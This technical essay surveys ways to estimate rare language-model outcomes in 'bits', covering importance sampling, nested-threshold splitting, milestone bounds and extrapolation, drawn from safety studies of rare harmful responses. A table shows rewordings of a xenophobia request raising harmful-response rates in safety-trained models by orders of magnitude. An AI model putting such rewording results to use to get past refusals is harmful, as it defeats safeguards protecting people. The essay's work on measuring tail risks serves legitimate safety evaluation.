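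We can avoid zeros when estimating a method's average score by drawing until the first success. If it comes on draw $M$, we estimate the score as $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{M-1}$ nats, the same sum that Beirami and colleagues use for KL. This estimate averages exactly $\ln(1/q)$. For rare results, a single estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.85 bits, and averaging over 100 prompts reduces this to about 0.19 bits. But an unusually good response may need millions of draws, and stopping before a success makes the average too low.

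### Methods the measure could borrow

Nobody appears to have published outcome bits for language model outputs. The quantile reward of Matrenok and colleagues is similar, but they don't convert it to bits.

Safety researchers have a similar problem when they try to estimate how often a model does something harmful but too rare to show up in testing. Their methods could also estimate how often a base policy writes something at least as good as a given response.

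Some of these studies hold the prompt fixed and estimate what share of responses have some property, as outcome bits require. Others vary the prompt, which can give a very different figure. If one prompt in 1,000 always triggers a behaviour and the rest never do, the rate over prompts is 1 in 1,000, but the rate for any single prompt is either 0 or 1.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, we draw from a different distribution, the proposal, which produces good responses more often, and then correct for the difference. With a proposal $\pi'$, the estimate is

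$$\hat q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\pi_0(y_i\mid x)}{\pi'(y_i\mid x)}\,\mathbf 1[\,y_i\succeq y\,],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the drawn response is at least as good as $y$ and 0 otherwise. The ratio is the response's weight. Suppose half of the proposal's responses are good enough, and each of these is 500 times as likely under the proposal as under the base policy. Each success then has a weight of 1/500, and 50 successes in 100 draws give an estimate of 1/1,000, or 9.97 bits. A hundred plain draws would probably have found nothing.

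The ideal proposal is the base policy restricted to responses at least as good as $y$. Every weight would then equal $q$, so a single draw would be enough. But we would already need to know $q$ to calculate the weight.

A poor proposal tends to make scores too high. If it almost never produces three quarters of the good responses (weighted by their probability under the base policy), the estimated share will usually be a quarter of the true share, and the score will be 2 bits too high. The sample doesn't show this error, because the missing responses aren't in it.

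Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on very rare events. They asked what share of random prompts would lead to a particular token in small models that always return the most probable next token. They used about 4.3 billion random prompts to find the true rates, and chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion (17 to 30 bits). Each method then had only 65,536 model runs to estimate those rates.

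Importance sampling did best, beating two methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate. The better of the two splits the values into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, so 65,536 samples give 4.3 billion combinations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which covers the same range of rates, notes that the parts are guaranteed only to be uncorrelated, not independent, so the results can be biased.

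Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates of other tokens. Nobody measuring a real 30-bit result would have those true rates, so the errors would probably be larger.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, held the prompt fixed and estimated how often five safety-trained models respond harmfully to each of 313 requests. They used a modified version of each model as the proposal. To keep the weights from varying too much, they blended the proposal with the original model, or switched to the original after the first few tokens. After the switch, both distributions give each token the same probability, so the weight stops changing. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 (13.3 bits)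 from 500 samples.

Angell and colleagues checked these estimates against 10,000 plain draws per request, leaving out requests for which no plain draw was harmful. They therefore couldn't check shares much smaller than 1 in 10,000, or about 13 bits. Some of their estimates are far smaller. One is $5\times10^{-12}$, or 37.5 bits, and its accuracy depends entirely on whether the proposal found the right responses. The method also needs each response's probability under both models, at the baseline's own sampling settings, and their version requires access to the model's weights.

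The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's text. The study is the closest in form to a measurement of outcome bits because it uses a fixed prompt and a graded score. The researchers asked how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, would continue one opening line with text that a standard readability formula rates as very hard to read.

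Their program repeatedly cuts the current story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result depending on its readability. The accepted stories follow an exponential tilt of the base policy, as in the solution for RLHF. Dorman and colleagues ran the program at ten tilt strengths in each direction and combined the results with 200,000 plain draws to reconstruct the base policy's whole distribution of scores. Adding up the probabilities of all scores at least as hard to read as a given story's gives $q$ for that story.

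For comparison, Dorman and colleagues also made about 4.2 million plain draws, using a similar number of tokens to the tilted runs. A 22-bit story would turn up about once in that many draws, and the tilted runs reached scores orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could detect. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full size, but Dorman and colleagues think these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. A tenfold error in a probability changes the result by only 3.3 bits.

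### Splitting into nested thresholds

Splitting estimates a one-in-1,000 probability as the product of three one-in-ten conditional probabilities. RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, searches for prompts that produce extremely long or repetitive responses. It draws 1,000 random prompts, scores the responses and sets a threshold that the top 100 reach. It then makes random changes to those 100 prompts, and keeps a change only if the new response still reaches the threshold. After 900 more evaluations, it has a new set of 1,000 prompts whose responses all reach the threshold, and the top 100 of these set the next threshold. Each completed level has a conditional probability of 0.1 and adds 3.32 bits.

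In one run, the target was a response of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort. The thresholds rose from 492 tokens to 1,022 and then 2,243, and 23.3% of the last set reached 6,000. The estimated probability is

$$0.1^3\times0.233=2.33\times10^{-4},$$

or 12.1 bits, of which three levels contribute 9.97 and the last step 2.1. The run took 3,700 evaluations, in which plain sampling would have expected less than one success.

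At this rate, estimating the probability of a 30-bit event would take about 8,200 evaluations. The errors would add up to about 0.4 bits if the samples at each level were independent, but they are not, because many of the prompts at each level descend from the same few. If the early levels include no samples from the region where most of the extreme responses are, later levels may never reach it. In each of four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the plain estimate's 95% interval, but the paper makes no claim about accuracy at much smaller probabilities.

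Ties can also bias the result. If 300 responses share the score at the threshold, the level's probability isn't 0.1. A pass-or-fail verifier is worse because it gives no intermediate scores to use as thresholds. For programs, we could use the number of tests passed as the score, but we would have to count the ties at each level.

RareTrap varies the prompt, but the same idea should work with the prompt fixed. We could cut the best responses at random points and have the base policy write new endings, as Dorman and colleagues do.

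With agents, milestones can replace thresholds. Suppose a task has four milestones, and an agent fails all ten attempts at each one, always starting with the earlier milestones already completed. Under the model in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), these 40 failures limit the chance of passing all four milestones in a row to about 0.00006, at 97.5% confidence. Completing the task in one uninterrupted run would then be worth at least 14 bits. With 40 failures at the whole task instead, the lower bound would be only 3.5 bits.

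The limit is weaker if the agent can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts at single milestones the agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. The answer is 169 if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. So the default for an agent has to specify both how many attempts it gets and what happens after a failure.

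These limits assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. They also assume that its chance of passing each milestone is never higher in a real run than in the test, whatever happened earlier in the run. That fails if a common cause affects every milestone. If an agent understands the task in one run out of ten, and passes both milestones when it does and neither when it doesn't, each milestone has a pass rate of 1/10. Multiplying the rates gives 1/100, or 6.6 bits, but the agent finishes one run in ten, which is only 3.3 bits.

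### Extrapolation

A third approach is to measure how a rate changes where events are common enough to observe, then extend the trend to rarer events. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each of several hundred prompts was to produce a given harmful response, then used the ten highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability among as many as 90,000 prompts.

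Under their formula, the score in bits of the harmful response, for the prompt most likely to produce it, falls as a power of the number of prompts. If that score is 16 bits among 100 prompts and 12 among 1,000, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by 3/4, so it would be 9 bits among 10,000 prompts and 6.75 among 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues forecast the probability of one exact harmful sentence, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or 5.6 bits. A simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution was off by 8.0 bits. Jones and colleagues used exact sentences in many experiments because a model can compute the probability of a given sentence in one pass. But other wordings would be just as harmful, so this probability is only a lower limit on $q$, and using it as an estimate could greatly overstate the bits. A smaller experiment accepted any response with a key word and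 estimated rates by repeated sampling. Its average error was only 0.6 bits, though the rates were high enough to measure with a few hundred samples.

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, hold the prompt fixed and extrapolate across models. They use Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and a variant of it that complies with harmful requests much more often. For each token, they take a weighted average of the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine token probabilities. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the variant) to 1 (the original). They measure how often the mixed model complies at intermediate weights. Once this rate is below 50%, its logarithm falls along a roughly straight line, so they extend the line to $\alpha=1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

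For example, if compliance is worth 3 bits at $\alpha=0.5$, 6 bits at 0.6 and 9 bits at 0.7, the line reaches 18 bits at $\alpha=1$. The rarest measured rate is about one in 500, so a few thousand draws could replace the several hundred thousand needed to measure the rate at $\alpha=1$ directly. The line is not guaranteed to stay straight, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it might not in other settings.

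The test of the method used requests that the original model hadn't complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to separate the requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from the rest. The method matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer attempts, and it also beat importance sampling. But the test only checks whether the estimates put the requests in the right order. Estimates that were all 5 bits too high would do equally well, so the result doesn't show how accurate the estimates would be in bits.

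Estimating very small shares by fitting a bell curve to the reward scores of a thousand fresh responses is risky, because the middle of a distribution is weak evidence about its tail. Under such a fit, a response 5 standard deviations above the mean would be worth 21.7 bits. Dorman and colleagues found strongly non-normal score distributions, and when Wu and Hilton tried a bell-curve fit, it did barely better than guessing the same probability every time.

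### Converting pass rates to bits

Any study that reports a model's pass rate on each problem provides the data needed to compute outcome bits, since a pass at rate $p$ is worth $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The judge that Angell and colleagues use to detect harmful responses works like a verifier if we rank responses by the preferences of an attacker who wants a harmful one. The table converts their estimated rates into bits for one request about spreading xenophobia and for the most effective of 25 rewordings of it.

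| Model | Rate, original request | Bits | Rate, reworded | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | $9.3\times10^{-7}$ | 20.0 | 0.19 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3\times10^{-7}$ | 22.9 | 0.28 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0\times10^{-4}$ | 12.3 | 0.45 | 1.2 |

A harmful response from Qwen2.5-7B measures 12.3 bits with the original wording and 1.2 bits with the new one. Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates favors those that err upward, so the reworded rates look a little too high. But noise can't explain differences this large, and Angell and colleagues confirmed with plain sampling that the rewordings with the highest estimates produce harmful responses sooner.

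Even 10,000 draws per request are too few to estimate the rate of harmful responses for many requests. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful response to 82% of the 313 requests, so for those we can say only that a harmful response is worth more than about 11.7 bits.

Tests of agents usually involve far fewer runs. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed all eight of its runs on 83 of 128 tasks. The paper notes that an agent with a one-in-ten chance of solving a task would fail all eight runs 43% of the time. At 95% confidence, eight failures show only that a solution measures more than 1.7 bits.

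With so few runs, much of the variation between tasks may be noise. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes tasks' true success probabilities from their observed rates, which also reflect noise from the limited number of runs. Suppose every task has a true pass rate of 1/8, so that a solution is always worth 3 bits. In eight runs each, 34% of the tasks would have no passes and 39% would have exactly one. The other 26% would have two or more, and their solutions would appear to be worth 2 bits or less. Converting the observed rates directly to bits would make equally hard tasks look easy, medium or impossible.

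A benchmark's overall pass rate doesn't give the average number of bits per problem. If a model passes one problem half the time and another once in 1,024 attempts, the solutions are worth 1 bit and 10 bits, an average of 5.5. The average pass rate is about 25%, which converts to only about 2 bits.
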